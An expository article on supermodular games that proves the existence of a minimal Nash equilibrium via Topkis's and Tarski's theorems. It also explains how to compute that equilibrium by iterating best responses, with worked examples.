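# Minimal Nash equilibria in supermodular games: existence, computation and selection

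## What is a supermodular game, and which of its equilibria is the minimal one?

In a supermodular game, several decision-makers each choose from options ordered from low to high, and a higher choice by one makes a higher choice more worthwhile for the others. Bank runs can have this form, because each depositor who withdraws gives the others more reason to withdraw. So can the spread of a communication system, which becomes more useful to join as more people join. In Peter Diamond's search model, traders spend effort looking for partners, and a trader's effort is more worthwhile when other traders search harder. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, place all three in this class, along with arms races and some kinds of price competition.

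Such situations often have several self-sustaining outcomes, called equilibria. For example, everybody may leave their money in the bank because everybody else does, or everybody may take it out for the same reason. A supermodular game always has a minimal equilibrium, in which every player's choice is no higher than in any other equilibrium.

In *Games of Strategic Complementarities*, Vives (2007) traces the idea of complementarity, that the value of doing more of one thing can rise with the amount of another, to Francis Edgeworth in 1881. Donald Topkis introduced supermodular games in 1979, proved that they have a smallest and a largest equilibrium, and gave an algorithm for finding both. (He used the word "submodular" in his title; a function f is submodular when −f is supermodular.) In 1985 Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer introduced the term most economists now use,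 "strategic complements". Vives (1990) used Topkis's methods to study which equilibria exist and how they are ordered, without the usual assumption that payoffs are quasiconcave (roughly, that a player's payoff has a single peak as the player's own strategy varies). In the same year, Milgrom and Roberts loosened the definition slightly, added many economic examples and extended the theory to players who reach an outcome by reasoning or learning.

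Whether people's decisions are complements is an empirical question, and the answer can differ within one industry. *Strategic complementarity in games*, a survey by Vives and Vravosinos (2024), cites Amiti and colleagues, who found strong complementarities in pricing among large Belgian manufacturers and none among small ones.

### Profiles, best responses and the order on them

A game has a set of players, and each player has a set of strategies and a payoff that depends on the strategies everyone chooses. A strategy profile x lists one strategy per player, where xᵢ is player i's strategy and x₋ᵢ is the list of everyone else's. A best response of player i to x₋ᵢ is a strategy that gives i the highest payoff available while the others play x₋ᵢ, and there may be more than one. A pure Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others'.

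"Pure" means that players pick definite strategies instead of randomising. Leaving out randomisation loses little. Vives and Vravosinos cite Echenique and Edlin's result that, when the complementarity between players is strict, any equilibrium in which two or more players randomise is unstable under a broad class of learning processes.

The orders on the players' strategies give a componentwise order on profiles, in which x ≤ y means that xᵢ ≤ yᵢ for every player i. If three players each choose 0 or 1, we can write a profile as a string of three digits. Then 010 lies below 110, because no digit is larger in 010. The order is only partial, because some profiles are incomparable, such as 110 and 011, which each have a 1 where the other has a 0.

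The meet of two profiles x and y, written x ∧ y, is the highest profile that lies below both, and the join, x ∨ y, is the lowest profile that lies above both. Under the componentwise order, the meet takes the smaller of each player's two entries and the join takes the larger, so the incomparable profiles 110 and 011 have meet 010 and join 111. A lattice is an ordered set in which every pair of elements has a meet and a join. It is complete if every non-empty subset, including infinite ones, has a greatest lower bound and a least upper bound in the set, as is the case for every finite lattice.

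Not every strategy set is a lattice. For example, a player who divides a budget of 1 between two activities can afford the plans (1, 0) and (0, 1), but any plan above both would put at least 1 into each activity and exceed the budget, so the pair has no join in the set of affordable plans. In *Supermodularity*, a set of lecture slides for an MIT game theory course, Yildiz gives the economic interpretation that activities are complementary in their constraints when doing one does not prevent doing the other, a condition that a binding budget violates.

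### The two conditions on payoffs

Increasing differences is the condition that links the players. Take a higher strategy a and a lower strategy a′ of player i. The gain from moving up is

uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a′, x₋ᵢ),

where uᵢ is player i's payoff. The condition requires that this gain never fall when the others' strategies rise. It restricts the gain from moving up and leaves the level of the payoff free. A depositor is worse off when others run on the bank, and yet the depositor's reason to run becomes stronger, so the game can still be supermodular. Payoffs that rise when the others choose higher strategies have a separate property, positive spillovers, which some supermodular games have and others lack.

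The remaining condition concerns a player who chooses several things at once, such as a firm that sets both the quality of a product and its advertising. It requires the payoff to be supermodular in the player's own strategy. A function f on a lattice is supermodular when, for all x and y,

f(x) + f(y) ≤ f(x ∧ y) + f(x ∨ y).

If quality and advertising are both on-off decisions, then setting x = (1, 0) and y = (0, 1) turns the formula into f(1, 0) + f(0, 1) ≤ f(0, 0) + f(1, 1). Rearranging gives f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) ≥ f(1, 0) − f(0, 0), which means that switching on quality is worth at least as much with advertising as without it.

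A game is supermodular if each player's strategy set is a complete lattice and each player's payoff is supermodular in their own strategy and has increasing differences in their own strategy and the other players' strategies. Milgrom and Roberts also require payoffs to be bounded above and to satisfy a form of continuity, which matters only when strategy sets are infinite.

Milgrom and Roberts take from Topkis a test for games with smooth payoffs. Suppose each strategy is a list of numbers, each free to vary over its own interval, and payoffs are twice continuously differentiable. The game is supermodular if ∂²uᵢ/∂s∂t ≥ 0 whenever s is one component of player i's strategy and t is either another component of i's strategy or any component of a rival's. The test does not restrict the second derivative of the payoff in a single component, so payoffs need not be concave.

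In a version of Diamond's search model with N traders, trader i exerts effort xᵢ and receives

α xᵢ · (sum of the others' efforts) − C(xᵢ),

where α is a positive constant and C is the cost of effort. Differentiating once by xᵢ and once by xⱼ leaves α, which is positive. The cost function drops out altogether. Let the cost be x³/3. If nobody else searches, effort has a cost and no return, so universal idleness is an equilibrium. If every trader exerts effort E, the marginal return to a trader's own effort is α(N − 1)E and its marginal cost is E², and the two balance at E = α(N − 1). Provided that level is feasible, it is an equilibrium too. The minimal equilibrium of this market is the one in which no one looks for anyone.

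Games with two actions per player are the simplest case, because the own-strategy condition holds automatically. The meet and join of two numbers are the smaller and the larger of them, so the inequality that defines supermodularity becomes an equality. *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria* (2019) calls the condition trivial in one dimension and nontrivial in two or more. With actions 0 and 1, each player also has only one upward move to examine, from 0 to 1. A profile is then equivalent to the set of players who choose 1, the meet of two profiles is the intersection of their sets, and the join is the union.

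### An example with five players

Five firms decide whether to adopt a common technical standard. Firm i chooses yᵢ = 1 if it adopts, or acts for short, and yᵢ = 0 if it does not. Its payoff is

yᵢ × (number of others acting − kᵢ + ½),

with thresholds k = 0, 1, 2, 4, 4 for players 1 to 5. A player who stays out gets 0. A player who acts gets a positive amount exactly when at least kᵢ others act, and the ½ is there to prevent ties.

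A player's gain from switching from 0 to 1 is the expression in brackets. It rises by 1 whenever any other player switches from 0 to 1, so increasing differences hold. The other conditions hold automatically because each player has only two actions, so the game is supermodular.

Of the 32 profiles, only 11100 and 11111 are equilibria. Player 1's gain from acting is at least ½ whatever the others do, so player 1 acts in every equilibrium. Player 2 needs one other player to act and has player 1, so player 2 also acts in every equilibrium. Player 3 needs two others and has players 1 and 2, so the same is true of player 3. Players 4 and 5 each need all four others to act. Since players 1, 2 and 3 do, each of these two wants to act if and only if the other does, so either both act or neither does.

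| Player | Threshold kᵢ | Gain from acting at 11100 | Gain from acting at 11111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2½ | 4½ |
| 2 | 1 | 1½ | 3½ |
| 3 | 2 | ½ | 2½ |
| 4 | 4 | −½ | ½ |
| 5 | 4 | −½ | ½ |

The minimal equilibrium is 11100. There the gains of players 4 and 5 are negative, so they stay out and receive 0. All five players are better off at 11111, where every gain is positive. But neither player 4 nor player 5 can get there alone, because whichever of them joined first would lose ½.

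### Minimal and least

In order theory, an element of a set is minimal if nothing else in the set lies below it. It is least, which is a stronger condition, if it lies below everything else. A set can have many minimal elements, but it can have at most one least element and may have none.

A minimal equilibrium need not be the least one. Suppose two players each receive yᵢ × (½ − yⱼ), so that each wants to act only if the other does not. The equilibria are 10 and 01. Neither lies below the other, so both are minimal and neither is least, and "the minimal equilibrium" would not refer to a single equilibrium.

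This problem does not arise in supermodular games, because the existence theorem guarantees a least equilibrium. Call it e, and let m be any equilibrium that is minimal in the weak sense. Since e is least, e ≤ m. Since no other equilibrium lies below m, e = m. The least equilibrium is therefore the only minimal one, which is why the literature can use "minimal", "least" and "smallest" for the same object.

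The equilibria of a supermodular game need not all be comparable with one another. *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games* (Neary, 2026) gives an example with six players on a network whose links are 1–6, 6–2, 2–3, 2–4 and 4–5. Each player prefers the higher of two actions when more than 60 per cent of their neighbours choose it. With 1 for the higher action and 0 for the lower, the game has four equilibria: 000000, 011110, 111001 and 111111. The least is 000000. The middle two are incomparable, so among the equilibria in which somebody takes the higher action, both are minimal and there is no least one.

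Taking each player's lowest action across several equilibria does not always give the minimal equilibrium. In the same example, the player-by-player minimum of the equilibria 011110 and 111001 is 011000. This is not an equilibrium, because only one of player 2's three neighbours, player 3, still takes the higher action, so player 2 would switch to the lower one.

### The order is a modelling choice

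Vives and Vravosinos describe the order on strategies as "a modeling choice of the researcher", and this choice can determine whether the theory applies. In the two-player game above, each player wants to act only if the other does not. If we relabel player 2's strategies so that staying out is the higher one, the equilibria 10 and 01 become 11 and 00. The game is now supermodular, with 00 as its least equilibrium and 11 as its greatest, although the players' payoffs have not changed.

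The best-known use of this device is the Cournot duopoly, in which two firms choose quantities and the price falls as total output rises. With price A − x₁ − x₂, firm 1 earns x₁(A − x₁ − x₂) minus its costs. The cross derivative is −1, the wrong sign for supermodularity, because extra output by one firm makes extra output by the other less profitable. Setting z₂ = −x₂, so that producing less counts as a higher strategy for firm 2, makes the cross derivative positive for both firms. Milgrom and Roberts credit Vives with showing that the reversal works for arbitrary continuous costs and for the wide range of demand functions under which more output by one firm lowers the other's marginal revenue.

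With three firms, reversing the order on some firms' strategies generally fails to make the game supermodular. Each firm's order is either kept or reversed, so at least two firms must be treated the same way. For those two, either both signs change or neither does, so their cross derivative stays negative. Reversal could work only if some pair of firms did not have a negative cross derivative to begin with.

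Whether a game is supermodular can depend on how its strategies are ordered. The multi-period arms race that Milgrom and Roberts analyse is supermodular if a higher strategy means a larger stock of weapons in every period, but not if it means more spending on new weapons in every period.

Which equilibrium is minimal depends on how strategies are ordered, so any claim about a minimal equilibrium is relative to a stated order. In the reversed Cournot duopoly, the minimal equilibrium is the one in which firm 1 produces least and firm 2 produces most, so it is not a low-activity outcome. In the five-player example, one could reverse every firm's order so that staying out counts as the higher strategy. The game would remain supermodular, because reversing the orders of both firms in a pair preserves the complementarity between them, but its minimal equilibrium would be the one in which all five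 firms adopt. Vives and Vravosinos caution that although a researcher who already knew the equilibria could construct an order that gives most games strategic complementarities, doing so would be of little practical use.

Transforming the payoffs can also make a game pass the test. An equilibrium depends only on which strategy each player prefers, so a strictly increasing transformation of a player's payoff does not change the equilibria. Taking logarithms is particularly useful in pricing games. A firm with unit cost c that sets price p and sells D units earns (p − c)D, which may fail the cross-derivative test. As long as price exceeds cost, its log-profit is log(p − c) + log D. A rival's price enters only through log D, so the test reduces to the cross derivative of log D in the two prices. This is non-negative when the firm's demand becomes no more price-elastic as rivals raise their prices.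 Milgrom and Roberts show that linear demand and several other standard demand systems meet this condition, including the logit form common in empirical work. A game that passes the test once payoffs are in logs is called log-supermodular.

Vives and Vravosinos note that when firms each sell several products under logit demand, profits are neither supermodular nor log-supermodular in a firm's own prices, although each firm's best prices still rise with its rivals' prices. Theorists therefore also study a wider class, games with strategic complementarities, whose definitions use only the ranking of payoffs or, in some cases, require only that best responses rise. *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria* extends all the structural and algorithmic properties it gives for supermodular games to the version based on rankings.

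## Why does a minimal equilibrium always exist?

Topkis's monotonicity theorem implies that every player has a lowest best response, which never falls when the other players' strategies rise. Tarski's fixed-point theorem then implies that the map from each profile to the players' lowest best responses has a lowest fixed point. This profile is the minimal equilibrium.

### Lowest best responses rise with the others' strategies

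A player can have several best responses, so the claim that best responses rise requires a way to compare sets. Economists use the strong set order, in which a set B is at least as high as a set A if, for every p in A and every q in B, the meet p ∧ q belongs to A and the join p ∨ q belongs to B. For sets of numbers, this means that an element of A can exceed an element of B only if both numbers belong to both sets. In an example from Yildiz, {1, 2, 3, 4} is higher than {0, 1, 2, 3} but not higher than {−0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5}, because 1.5 exceeds 1 but does not belong to {1, 2, 3, 4}.

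Let u(x, y) be a player's payoff from strategy x when the others play y. By Topkis's theorem, if u is supermodular in x and has increasing differences in x and y, then the player's set of best responses rises in the strong set order as y rises.

To prove it, take y′ ≤ y, let x′ be a best response to y′, and let x be a best response to y. Then

A player's least best response, when it exists, never falls when the other players' strategies rise. To see this, let u be the player's payoff, let y′ ≤ y be two profiles of the others' strategies, and let x and x′ be best responses to y and y′. Then

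0 ≤ u(x′, y′) − u(x ∧ x′, y′)
≤ u(x′, y) − u(x ∧ x′, y)
≤ u(x ∨ x′, y) − u(x, y)
≤ 0.

The first inequality holds because x′ is optimal against y′, the second by increasing differences, the third by supermodularity in the player's own strategy, and the last because x is optimal against y. All the terms are therefore zero, so x ∧ x′ is also a best response to y′. If x′ is the least best response to y′, then x′ ≤ x ∧ x′, and hence x′ ≤ x.

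The first inequality holds because x′ is optimal against y′. The second follows from increasing differences, since moving up from x ∧ x′ to x′ gains at least as much when the others play higher. The third rearranges the definition of supermodularity, and the last holds because x is optimal against y. Since the chain begins and ends at zero, every difference in it is zero. Hence x ∧ x′ is a best response to y′ and x ∨ x′ is a best response to y, as the strong set order requires.

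Setting y = y′ shows that the meet of two best responses to y is also a best response to y. If the player has finitely many strategies, the meet of all the best responses to y is therefore the lowest best response. For an infinite strategy set, Milgrom and Roberts prove that a lowest best response exists when the set is a complete lattice and the payoff satisfies a continuity condition described below.

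It remains to show that the lowest best response rises with y. Let l′ be the lowest best response to y′ and l the lowest best response to y. By the theorem, l ∧ l′ is a best response to y′, so l′ ≤ l ∧ l′, and therefore l′ ≤ l. In the five-firm example, firm 3's lowest best response is 0 when fewer than two other firms adopt the standard, and 1 otherwise.

### The lowest fixed point is the minimal equilibrium

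Let b(x) be the profile of every player's lowest best response to x. By Topkis's theorem, b is monotone, meaning that b(x) ≤ b(y) whenever x ≤ y. Tarski (1955) proved in *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications* that a monotone map from a complete lattice to itself has a least fixed point, which for b is the infimum (greatest lower bound) of all x with b(x) ≤ x.

Let D be the set of profiles in which every player plays at or above their lowest best response. D is not empty because it contains the highest profile, and it has an infimum e because the lattice is complete. Three steps show that b(e) = e.

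1. Take any x in D. Since e ≤ x and b is monotone, b(e) ≤ b(x) ≤ x. So b(e) lies below every element of D, and since e is the greatest such lower bound, b(e) ≤ e.
2. Apply b to both sides of b(e) ≤ e. This gives b(b(e)) ≤ b(e), so b(e) itself belongs to D.
3. Since e lies below every element of D, e ≤ b(e). Together with step 1, this gives b(e) = e.

At e every player plays a best response, so e is a Nash equilibrium. Now let x be any other equilibrium. Each player's strategy in x is a best response, though perhaps not the lowest one, so b(x) ≤ x. Hence x belongs to D, and e ≤ x. The minimal equilibrium is therefore

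e = inf {x : b(x) ≤ x}.

In the five-firm example, D contains only 11100 and 11111. The profile 11110 is not in D because firm 5 wants to adopt when the other four firms do. The infimum of D is 11100, which is the minimal equilibrium.

The player-by-player minimum of several equilibria need not be an equilibrium, so taking the infimum of the equilibria directly would not prove that a minimal equilibrium exists. The minimum of two members of D, however, is always in D. If x and y belong to D, then b(x ∧ y) lies below both b(x) and b(y), and hence below both x and y, so x ∧ y belongs to D too. For example, 011000 is the minimum of two equilibria in Neary's network game, and it belongs to D because b(011000) = 001000, which lies below 011000.

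Tarski found the theorem in 1939 but did not publish it until 1955. It generalises a result about families of sets that he and Bronisław Knaster proved in 1927. His proof constructs the greatest fixed point and then obtains the least one by reversing the order. The same reversal proves that a supermodular game has a greatest equilibrium.

### What goes wrong without each assumption

Completeness ensures that the infimum e exists. Suppose instead that two players choose numbers in [0, 1), which is not complete because it excludes 1, and that each player i receives −(xᵢ − (1 + xⱼ)/2)². The cross derivative is 1, so increasing differences hold. Each player's unique best response is halfway between the other's choice and 1. Only (1, 1) satisfies both conditions, and the players cannot choose it, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

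Davis (1955), in *A Characterization of Complete Lattices*, proved that every incomplete lattice has a monotone map without a fixed point, so among lattices, Tarski's theorem holds only for complete ones. But the strategy set does not have to be a lattice. Che, Kim and Kojima (2026), in *Monotone Comparative Statics without Lattices*, extend the theorem to any set that has a lowest and a highest element and in which every chain (a subset whose elements are all comparable) has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. For example, their set {(0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (2,1), (1,2), (3,3)} is not a lattice, because (1,0) and (0,1) have two minimal upper bounds, (2,1) and (1,2), and therefore no join. Every monotone map on this set still has a least fixed point. The extension is consistent with Davis's result because any lattice that meets these conditions is complete.

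When strategy sets are infinite, each player's payoff must be upper semicontinuous in the player's own strategy. This means the payoff cannot drop at the limit of a rising or falling chain of strategies, although it may jump up there. *Nash equilibria of quasisupermodular games* (Yu, 2024) gives an example in which this condition fails. Player 1 chooses s in [0, 1] and receives 1 if s is positive and 0 if s = 0. Player 2 chooses two numbers in [0, 1] and receives their sum plus s. Every profile in which s is positive and player 2 chooses (1, 1) is an equilibrium. There is a greatest equilibrium but no least one, because there is no smallest positive s.

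Milgrom and Roberts also assume that payoffs are continuous in the other players' strategies. Neither the proof from Tarski's theorem nor Yu's existence theorem uses this assumption. But when strategy sets are infinite, continuity affects whether iteration from the bottom reaches an equilibrium.

Supermodularity in a player's own strategy matters only when a player makes several choices at once. Consider a firm that can run project A, project B, both or neither, and a supplier that can invest or not. Let a = 1 if the firm runs A, b = 1 if it runs B, and y = 1 if the supplier invests, with each variable 0 otherwise. The firm receives a + 2by − 4ab and the supplier receives y(2a − 1). Increasing differences hold for both players, because neither player's gain from a higher choice falls when the other chooses higher. But the term −4ab makes the projects substitutes, so the firm's payoff is not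 supermodular in its own strategy. If the supplier doesn't invest, the firm runs only A, and the supplier then prefers to invest. If the supplier invests, the firm runs only B, and the supplier then prefers not to invest, so no pure equilibrium exists.

Supermodularity can also guarantee that a best choice exists. Milgrom and Roberts credit Michihiro Kandori with an example in which a function that is not supermodular has no maximum. The domain consists of (0, 0), (1, 1) and all points with positive coordinates that sum to 1. It is a complete lattice, and no chain in it has more than three elements, so every function on it satisfies the continuity condition. But the function x₁ − x₂, which is not supermodular on this set, has no maximum because it comes arbitrarily close to 1 without reaching it.

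Increasing differences make each player's best responses rise with the others' strategies. Matching pennies doesn't have increasing differences. Two players each choose 0 or 1, and player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. Player 1's gain from switching from 0 to 1 rises from −2 to +2 as player 2's choice goes from 0 to 1, while player 2's gain from the same switch falls from +2 to −2 as player 1's choice goes from 0 to 1. In every profile one of the players wants to switch, so the game has no pure equilibrium. Reversing the order of one player's strategies doesn't produce increasing differences, because player 1's gain then falls and player 2's rises.

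A game without increasing differences may have pure equilibria but no least one. An example is the earlier two-player game in which each player wants to act only if the other does not.

### Why only the ranking of payoffs matters

Pure equilibria depend only on how players rank their strategies, but the proof of Topkis's theorem above compares differences between payoffs. Milgrom and Shannon (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*, replaced the theorem's two conditions with weaker ones that use only rankings.

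A function f is quasi-supermodular if, for all x and x′,

f(x′) ≥ f(x ∧ x′) implies f(x ∨ x′) ≥ f(x),

and the same implication holds with > in both places. This replaces supermodularity in a player's own strategy. Single crossing replaces increasing differences. It requires that if a higher strategy is at least as good as a lower one, it stays at least as good when the others' strategies rise, and that if it is strictly better, it stays strictly better.

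The earlier proof still works, with implications in place of differences. Let x′ be optimal against y′ and x optimal against a higher y. Then u(x′, y′) ≥ u(x ∧ x′, y′). By single crossing, u(x′, y) ≥ u(x ∧ x′, y), and by quasi-supermodularity, u(x ∨ x′, y) ≥ u(x, y). So x ∨ x′ is also optimal against y. If x ∧ x′ were not optimal against y′, the first inequality would be strict, and so would the others. Then x ∨ x′ would do strictly better than x against y, which is impossible because x is optimal.

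This argument doesn't require adding or subtracting payoffs, so the result still holds after any strictly increasing transformation of a player's payoff. The theory therefore covers log-supermodular games, including Jennifer Reinganum's model of firms racing for a patent, which Milgrom and Roberts cite as supermodular only after taking logarithms of the payoffs. In Yu's version, payoffs can belong to any set whose elements are all ranked, even if they aren't numbers.

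A minimal equilibrium exists under only half of these conditions. The proof that x ∧ x′ is optimal against y′ uses only the strict implications, and it is why the lowest best response exists and rises. Che and colleagues use this asymmetry to analyse price competition between firms that sell identical products, where the firm with the lowest price takes the whole market. If the rival charges less than a firm's unit cost, the firm can do no better than earn zero, so every price above the rival's is a best response. If the rival then raises its price well above that cost, the firm can profit by undercutting it, and very high prices are no longer best responses. The highest best response has fallen, so single crossing fails. The strict implications still hold, and with a finite set of possible prices the game has a lowest equilibrium.

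The ordinal conditions are harder to work with than the original ones. Vives and Vravosinos point out that the ordinal conditions have no equivalent test in terms of derivatives, and that the sum of two functions that satisfy them may not satisfy them. In Yu's example, x₁ and −x₂ are both quasi-supermodular on the four-point lattice (1,1), (2,3), (3,2), (4,5), but their sum is not. The sum is higher at (3,2) than at the meet (1,1), yet it is no higher at the join (4,5) than at (2,3). This failure under addition is a problem whenever players care about expected payoffs, which are weighted sums.

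Milgrom and Shannon's conditions are necessary and sufficient for a demanding form of monotonicity, in which optimal choices must rise across all suitably ordered feasible sets. A player in a given game has one strategy set, so best responses can rise even when the conditions fail. Amir and Rietzke (2025), in *A Comment on “Monotone Comparative Statics”*, show how to relax quasi-supermodularity when comparing only two situations. They require only that some quasi-supermodular function lie between the two payoff functions, meaning that any upward move that improves the lower payoff also improves the middle function, and any that improves the middle function also improves the higher payoff. For example, suppose a polluting monopolist chooses output and research spending under either a tax on emissions or a subsidy for research. If its profit without either policy is quasi-supermodular, and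 emissions depend only on output and rise with it, then its optimal choices are higher under the subsidy, even if its payoff is not quasi-supermodular under either policy.

### The equilibria form a complete lattice

Tarski's theorem also implies that the fixed points of b form a complete lattice. These fixed points are the equilibria in which everyone uses their lowest best response. When a player has several best responses, there can be other equilibria. In 1994 Lin Zhou extended Tarski's theorem to maps that send each point to a set of points. He applied this extension to the full best-response map and concluded that all the pure equilibria of a supermodular game form a complete lattice. This means that for any collection of equilibria, there is a lowest equilibrium above all of them and a highest equilibrium below all of them.

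*Existence and Structure of Nash Equilibria for Supermodular Games* (Yu, 2024) corrects a mistake in Zhou's proof. Zhou had assumed that a compact subset of a complete lattice is always closed in the interval topology, the topology generated by the order. For a counterexample, take infinitely many mutually incomparable elements and add one element below them all and one above them all. Removing one of the incomparable elements leaves a subset that is compact but not closed. Zhou's theorem is still true, and Yu's corrected version also covers games in which one player's choice restricts what another may choose.

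The player-by-player minimum or maximum of two equilibria may not be an equilibrium, so the equilibria are generally not a sublattice of the set of profiles. In Neary's game, the player-by-player minimum of the equilibria 011110 and 111001 is 011000, but the highest equilibrium below both is 000000.

### Comparison with Nash's theorem

Nash's existence theorem applies to every game with finitely many players and strategies, whether or not the strategies are complements, but the equilibrium it guarantees may require players to randomise. In matching pennies, each player chooses 0 and 1 with equal probability. The proof relies on expected payoffs being continuous and on the set of mixed strategies being convex, meaning that any weighted average of two mixed strategies is also a mixed strategy. The corresponding theorem for pure equilibria with continuous strategies usually assumes convex strategy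 sets and quasiconcave payoffs. It does not apply to the five-firm example, because a firm must either adopt the standard or not, with no option in between. Nash's theorem also does not order the equilibria, so it cannot be used to identify a lowest one.

Applying Tarski's theorem directly to mixed strategies does not work in general, because mixed strategies need not form a lattice. Che and colleagues illustrate this with a player who makes two yes-or-no choices. One lottery gives (0,0) or (1,1) with equal probability, and another gives (1,0) or (0,1) with equal probability. Under stochastic dominance, the usual order on lotteries, this pair has no meet, or greatest lower bound, because at least two different lotteries are maximal among those below both. These include an even chance of (0,0) or (1,0) and an even chance of (0,0) or (0,1).

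No mixed equilibrium of a supermodular game lies below the minimal equilibrium e. Given a mixed equilibrium of a finite game, let mᵢ be the meet of the strategies player i uses with positive probability. Averaging over the others' random choices preserves supermodularity and increasing differences, so Topkis's theorem applies to expected payoffs. Since the others never play below m, every strategy player i uses is at or above i's lowest best response to m. Hence b(m) ≤ m, so m belongs to D and e ≤ m. Che and colleagues prove the same bound for infinite games without assuming that payoffs are continuous.

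## How does iterating best responses from the bottom find it?

The formula e = inf {x : b(x) ≤ x} proves that the minimal equilibrium exists, but using it directly would mean checking every profile in the game. When strategy sets are finite, a shorter method is to start every player at their lowest strategy, have them all switch to their lowest best responses, and repeat until nobody changes strategy.

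### The algorithm and its proof

As before, b(x) is the profile of every player's lowest best response to x.

1. Let x⁰ be the profile in which every player uses their lowest strategy.
2. Compute xᵗ⁺¹ = b(xᵗ).
3. If xᵗ⁺¹ = xᵗ, stop. Otherwise, return to step 2.

By induction, no player's strategy ever decreases along the path. The starting point x⁰ is the lowest strategy profile, so x⁰ ≤ x¹. If xᵗ⁻¹ ≤ xᵗ, then applying the monotone map b to both sides gives xᵗ ≤ xᵗ⁺¹.

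The path also never passes an equilibrium. Let z be any equilibrium. Then x⁰ ≤ z, and if xᵗ ≤ z, then

xᵗ⁺¹ = b(xᵗ) ≤ b(z) ≤ z.

The first inequality holds because b is monotone, and the second because z is an equilibrium.

In a finite game a path cannot rise forever, so it reaches a profile with x = b(x), which is an equilibrium. This equilibrium lies at or below every other, so it is the minimal one. *Existence of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Finite Noncooperative Games* (2026) uses the same construction to prove that a pure equilibrium exists. The existence proof for finite games therefore does not need Tarski's theorem.

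Every profile on the path is a lower bound on every equilibrium, so a run that stops early still gives some information. Nor does the run have to start at the very bottom. Write bᵗ for t applications of b. If x ≤ e, then

bᵗ(x⁰) ≤ bᵗ(x) ≤ bᵗ(e) = e.

The left-hand side eventually equals e, so bᵗ(x) does too. A modeller who knows a lower bound on the minimal equilibrium can start from there and save some rounds.

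In the five-firm example, firm i adopts the standard when at least kᵢ others do, with thresholds 0, 1, 2, 4 and 4.

| Round | Profile | Firms that want to change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00000 | Firm 1, which needs no others |
| 1 | 10000 | Firm 2, which needs one other |
| 2 | 11000 | Firm 3, which needs two others |
| 3 | 11100 | None, since firms 4 and 5 each need four others and see three |

The fourth application of b returns 11100 again, and the run stops.

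Starting every player at their highest strategy and iterating highest best responses finds the greatest equilibrium. The proof is the same with every inequality reversed. In the example, the run starts at 11111 and stops immediately, because each firm sees four others adopting and wants to stay in.

### Taking turns

In the version above, all players update their strategies at the same time. Topkis also gave a round-robin version, in which players update one after another, each responding to the changes already made in that pass. Ranzato (2015), in *Abstract Interpretation of Supermodular Games*, calls this the Robinson–Topkis algorithm. The algorithm stops after a full pass in which no player changes strategy.

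If the five firms move in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, the first pass reaches 11100. Firm 1 adopts, firm 2 adopts because firm 1 has, firm 3 adopts because both have, and firms 4 and 5 stay out. A second pass confirms the result, bringing the total to 10 best-response calculations. Simultaneous updating takes four rounds of five calculations, or 20. In the order 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, only one firm joins per pass, so round-robin updating also takes 20.

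Round-robin updating never needs more passes than simultaneous updating needs rounds. When a player moves in a given pass, the others' strategies are at least as high as in the corresponding simultaneous round, so the player's lowest best response is at least as high too.

The order of moves affects the number of steps but not the end point. Suppose players revise one at a time in any order, each moving to their lowest best response. Two facts hold at the bottom profile and after every move:

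- The current profile x is at or below the minimal equilibrium e. When player i moves, the new strategy is bᵢ(x) ≤ bᵢ(e) = eᵢ.
- No player's lowest best response is below their current strategy, so x ≤ b(x). When player i moves up, the others' lowest best responses can only rise, and player i is now at theirs.

The run therefore stops only when x = b(x). This x is an equilibrium at or below e, so x = e. The players can move in any order, as long as every player who wants to move eventually gets a turn.

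### Ties

The proof relies on players choosing their lowest best response. Suppose two players each choose 0 or 1, with payoffs

u₁ = s₁s₂ and u₂ = s₂(s₁ − ½).

The game is supermodular, and its equilibria are (0, 0) and (1, 1). At (0, 0), player 1 gets 0 from either strategy, while player 2 strictly prefers 0. If players choose their lowest best responses, neither moves and the run correctly stops at (0, 0). If they choose their highest best responses, player 1 moves to 1. Player 2 then gains ½ by moving to 1, and the run ends at (1, 1).

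The step b(z) ≤ z fails for highest best responses, because a player's highest best response to an equilibrium z can be above the player's strategy in z. The iteration can therefore pass z. It ends at the lowest equilibrium in which everybody plays their highest best response, which can be above the minimal equilibrium.

A program that checks strategies from lowest to highest returns the lowest best response if it replaces its current best only when it finds a strictly higher payoff (`>`). If it also replaces the current best when payoffs are equal (`>=`), it returns the highest best response.

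Some models assume a rule for breaking ties. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021) fixes how indifferent players choose, so the equilibria are exactly the fixed points of a single best-response function. Such a rule can change which equilibria the model has. If indifferent players always choose 1 in the game above, (0, 0) is no longer an equilibrium.

### Testing whether the equilibrium is unique

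Every equilibrium lies between the end points of the upward and downward runs, so the game has exactly one pure equilibrium if the end points are the same and at least two if they differ. *Computations and Complexities of Tarski's Fixed Points and Supermodular Games* (2020) treats finding an equilibrium and deciding whether it is unique as separate problems. Running from both the bottom and the top solves both problems.

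Even when the two end points differ, a player who uses the same strategy in both must use it in every equilibrium. In the five-firm example, firms 1, 2 and 3 adopt in both end points, 11100 and 11111, so they adopt in every equilibrium. But Milgrom and Roberts note that the lowest and highest profiles of the whole game can both be equilibria, in which case the bounds do not rule out any profile.

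Ranzato ran the algorithm on three firms that sell substitute products, such as cans of beer. Each firm sets a price between €1.00 and €2.30 in steps of 5 cents, which gives 27 prices per firm and 19,683 profiles. Round-robin updating from the lowest prices took 12 best-response calculations to finish at (1.80, 1.90, 1.95). Updating from the highest prices took 9 and finished at the same profile, so the equilibrium is unique.

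The run from the bottom must use lowest best responses, and the run from the top must use highest best responses. Ranzato also gives a game in which two players each choose a whole number from 1 to 6, with equilibria (2, 3) and (5, 4). With highest best responses, the run from (6, 6) stops at (5, 4). But player 1 is indifferent there between 5 and 2, so a program that used lowest best responses in this run too would move player 1 down to 2, and player 2 would then move to 3. Both runs would end at (2, 3), and the user would wrongly conclude that the equilibrium is unique.

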